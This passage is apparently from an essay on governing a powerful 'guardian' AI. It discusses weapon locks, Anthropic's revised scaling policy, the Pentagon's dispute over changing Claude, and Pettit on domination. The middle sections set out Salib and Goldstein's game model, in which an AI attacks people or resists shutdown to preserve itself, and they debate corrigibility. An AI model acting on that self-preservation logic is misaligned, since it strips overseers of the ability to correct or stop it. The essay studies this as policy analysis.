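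An AI that would never attack anyone might still help build a successor that would. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to help build the next unless the next had the same guarantee. But developers need to be able to change an AI's goals to correct mistakes, and this plan would deliberately take away some of that ability. Someone could also use the same technique to make bad principles permanent. So a complete foreclosure guarantee would solve the problem of untrustworthy controllers by taking away much of their power to correct the AI.

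A narrower guarantee would restrict the weapons and leave the rest of the AI open to correction. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The owner might fake an attack to make such a weapon fire. A weapon that switched itself off outside a certain area would be easier to build, since it would need to detect only its own location. A guardian's drones could have a limit like this, though it would not protect the people inside the area.

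Nuclear weapons have locks that stop anyone from firing them without authorisation. These locks restrain individual officers but not the military as a whole, because the people at the top have the codes. A lock on a guardian's weapons would likewise not restrain the guardian's controllers if they held the key.

Laws written for human armies may not cover an AI attack. Patell and Guest cite a 2014 bill that would have required the president to consult Congress about significant armed conflicts. It defined these as combat operations involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. An AI might carry out a devastating strike in an afternoon without any soldiers. Congress never passed the bill, but a law limiting a guardian's controllers could easily have a similar gap.

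Patell and Guest conclude that the United States would find it hard to reassure rivals who were very confident that it would get the advantage and want to trample them, though it might succeed with a great deal of policy work and some technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about the likelier case, in which rivals are unsure. In the example, a rival that is certain the advantage is coming will wait only if it sees at most a 20 percent chance that the United States would misuse it. If the rival thinks the advantage has only a 40 percent chance of arriving, it will wait even if it sees a 50 percent chance of misuse. The promise not to misuse the advantage also needs to last only a few years if rivals expect to catch up.

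This conclusion is less reassuring for people who already live under a guardian. Once it is running, everyone knows that its controllers have the advantage, and everyone else may be unable to catch up.

### A promise that its maker could amend

AI companies already make promises that no outsider can fully enforce. In September 2023, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and release if a model was about to reach a dangerous level of ability before adequate safeguards were ready.

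Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The company therefore separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do, and wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

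Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to put some of the higher safeguards in place. Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to announce that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

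Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that some now consider AI companies' safety commitments worthless. But the old policy contained an escape clause. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, and the second also allowed this when a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund fault the company for letting people think the promise was firmer than it was. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they decided that, on balance, it was better for the company to admit this than to leave a promise in place that it would not follow.

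Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who wrote that the company was no longer "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The comparison overstates how binding the old policy was, because Anthropic could rewrite its own rules and Ulysses could not untie himself. Under the new policy, the chief executive and a safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May 2026.

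Anthropic did not weaken the safeguards it already had, and it still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has better protections than its own. This conditional promise is easier to keep because keeping it does not make the company fall behind less careful rivals. It works somewhat like FairBot, a program that cooperates once it can prove that the other program will. But Anthropic cannot read its competitors' plans as FairBot reads a program, and it judges the evidence itself.

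Anthropic was under pressure from competitors. A sovereign by definition has none at home, but a government in charge of a guardian might have rivals abroad, and it could give the same reason for removing a safeguard that slowed it down.

### The Pentagon and the power to change Claude

Anthropic also disagreed with the US government over who should decide what Claude may do. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic later asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

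When the talks failed, the government declared Anthropic a risk to its supply chain. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The judge called the government's record of its reasons "slim".

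Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the government had used two different laws (Anthropic's appeal brief, 2026). Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that a judge in California found in August 2026 that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI, and that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation in September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had good reason to worry that Anthropic would alter Claude to prevent it from doing security work that the Pentagon thought its contract allowed. Anthropic's lawyer had argued that the government could choose not to buy the model if it disliked it (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

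The majority accepted that a developer's ability to change a model could itself be a danger to the customer, so it did not have to find that Anthropic had sabotaged anything. That reasoning is hard to dismiss, since an army would not want a supplier to be able to disable its weapons during a war. But a developer's refusal can also protect the public from the customer. If only the government could change the model, people would have to rely on the government to rule out mass surveillance. The phrase "all lawful purposes" would protect them only as well as the law did, and a government that controls a guardian might also be able to change the law.

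Both sides in this dispute could go to court, and each won once. The courts could help because officials generally obey their rulings, but a judge might have much less influence over people who control a guardian that could do the officials' work.

### Can people promise not to switch it off?

A guardian that people can switch off has to rely on their promises, and if it expects them to switch it off for no good reason, it may resist. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* studies this problem for AI systems that are roughly as capable as people but have different goals. In their basic model, each side either tries to disable the other permanently or leaves it alone.

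| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI attacks** | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **The AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and each gets 1,000, although peace would have given each 3,000.

People could offer the AI some basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. Suppose they then make the AI work mostly for them, which leaves it with 1,500 and them with 3,500. The AI prefers this to fighting for 1,000, and people prefer it to leaving the AI alone. But people could keep more for themselves by withdrawing the protections, so they are always tempted to do so. If they expect the AI to grow stronger, they also have a reason to destroy it while they can. The AI can foresee this, so it has little reason to believe the offer.

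Even a promise that the AI believed might not prevent a war. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the AI at least 1,000 to make it obey. That would leave them with at most 2,999, which is less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone. But leaving it alone would tempt it to attack them.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can. A contract not to start a war would be useless, because the loser would have no court left to sue in. But courts could enforce ordinary bargains, such as one in which people supply computing time and an AI develops a vaccine. Both sides would gain from these bargains, so they would have more to lose by fighting.

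Suppose trade is worth an extra *g* a year to each side. Attacking a peaceful opponent brings 2,000 more than leaving it alone, but it ends the trade. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trade is worth 10*g* in total, so neither side gains by attacking a peaceful opponent if *g* is at least 200. But if one side expects the other to attack, it still does better by attacking too. So trade makes peace possible, but each side still needs a reason to expect the other to choose it.

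In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) write that courts could fine an AI that owned property. An AI that already expects people to destroy it has nothing to lose, so no further punishment will deter it.

The proposal to give AIs property and contract rights suits AIs that are weaker than the police. A guardian strong enough to stop every government could ignore a court's judgment, and if it also enforced the courts' rulings, it would have to enforce them against itself. People could also repeal an AI's property rights if seizing its property became worth more to them than trading with it. Contracts may be most useful for keeping the peace with AIs other than the guardian, which would leave the guardian with less to do.

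People would not have to promise anything to a guardian that didn't mind being corrected. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when people try to change it or shut it down. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out a paradox in asking this of an AI far more capable than people, since it would have to accept limits that it could overcome. It might want to accept them, but then people must first work out how to give it the right wants. Its design might make resistance impossible, but no one has demonstrated this for so capable an AI. Or it might be too weak to resist, but then it is not the superior AI people had in mind. Rost allows that an AI might also decide for itself that keeping people's trust would help it do its job.

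Weakness is a more promising answer for a guardian than for Rost's superintelligent ruler, as long as people acting together are still stronger than the guardian.

### Is a kindly master good enough?

Suppose the guardian protects everyone's rights and its controllers never misuse it. The philosopher Philip Pettit would still object if only their good will stopped them. He defines freedom as non-domination, which means that no one has unchecked power over you, even if they never use it.

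*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes Pettit's definition, under which one person dominates another by being able to interfere in the other's choices "with impunity and at will". Pettit's example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave can do as he likes only while the master stays kind, so he will probably take care not to displease the master. People under a guardian might likewise avoid criticising it, even if it had never punished anyone for doing so.

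One reply is that reliable protection is what matters. Some philosophers hold that only actual interference makes people unfree, and a prisoner in a private jail would surely accept rescue by a guardian that answered to no one. People without a guardian also live under unchecked power, held by violent husbands, gangs and corrupt police, and a guardian could take that power away. Hobbes argued in the same way for preferring one sovereign to many lesser powers, and his argument is stronger if the guardian really doesn't harm the people it protects.

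Hamilton also describes an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that rule by algorithm could reduce domination. In their view, an algorithm has no will of its own, leaves officials less discretion and, unlike a person, can't be made unfair by hunger or a bad mood. They add that citizens must have equal influence over the people in charge of the algorithm, or it may just carry out its makers' wishes. A guardian that planned and pursued goals would be much closer to having a will than a program that scores loan applications.

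The strength of Pettit's objection depends on why the guardian is reliable. A guardian that could shoot innocent people but is too kind to do so is like the kindly master. The objection is much weaker if the guardian is unable to shoot them, because it then lacks that power over them. So Pettit's view gives people a reason to prefer a lock that prevents such shootings over reliance on the guardian's conscience, even if both would work equally well. The controllers must not be free to remove the lock, though, because they would then be the masters.

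The political scientist Robert Dahl criticised what he called guardianship, the idea that those who know best should rule. According to Rost's summary, Dahl thought that no one could in practice have the knowledge and virtue this requires of rulers. A superintelligent AI might have the knowledge, which would remove part of Dahl's case, but it would still need the virtue. Its knowledge would also not answer the philosopher David Estlund, who argued that being an expert does not make someone the boss. For example, a doctor may know what her patient should eat, but that does not give her the right to control his diet.

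Rost examined a superintelligent AI with a limited job. People could override it and voted regularly on whether to keep it. He judged it against six standards that people apply to bodies such as central banks and courts, and found deep problems with four. The AI was likely to take on more and more work, and its failure could be catastrophic because everything depended on one system. Rost thinks better institutions might solve these two problems. The other two are how a ruler can justify itself to people who cannot follow its reasoning, and how those people can avoid domination by something permanently more capable than they are. He thinks political theory has no answer yet to either.

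He also argues that checks that normally back one another up would fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, legislators can still see whether prices are stable, question the bank's head and appoint someone else. If overseers cannot judge an AI's work, they learn little from its explanations or from questioning it, and they do not know when to dismiss it.

Rost considers the objection that an AI ruler was bound to fail his standards because he took them from democratic theory. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards. This reply only partly answers the objection, because none of those institutions is far more intelligent than the people it governs.

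A guardian with a narrow job may do better than Rost's ruler. People can tell that someone is in jail without charge even if they can't follow the jailer's reasoning. Rost suggests restricting such an AI to matters where people can judge the results. Secret surveillance and subtle manipulation would be harder to judge, because the victims might never know about them.

But the job might not stay narrow. Legislators who saw the guardian doing well could expand its role through a series of votes, each sensible on its own. The Romans limited their dictators to six months, and in 458 BC Cincinnatus ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once. Rost notes that a dictator's fellow citizens could punish him for staying on, which may not be true of a guardian or its controllers.

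Pettit's view also affects who should hold the switch, because he thinks a state avoids dominating its citizens only if they have "equally shared control" over those in power. He would therefore reject three controllers whom no one else could remove, even if they were honest. He might accept controllers whom voters could replace, provided the controllers could not use the guardian to stay in office. The builders could make the guardian stop obeying a controller whose term had ended, but this would protect people only if the controllers could not change that rule.
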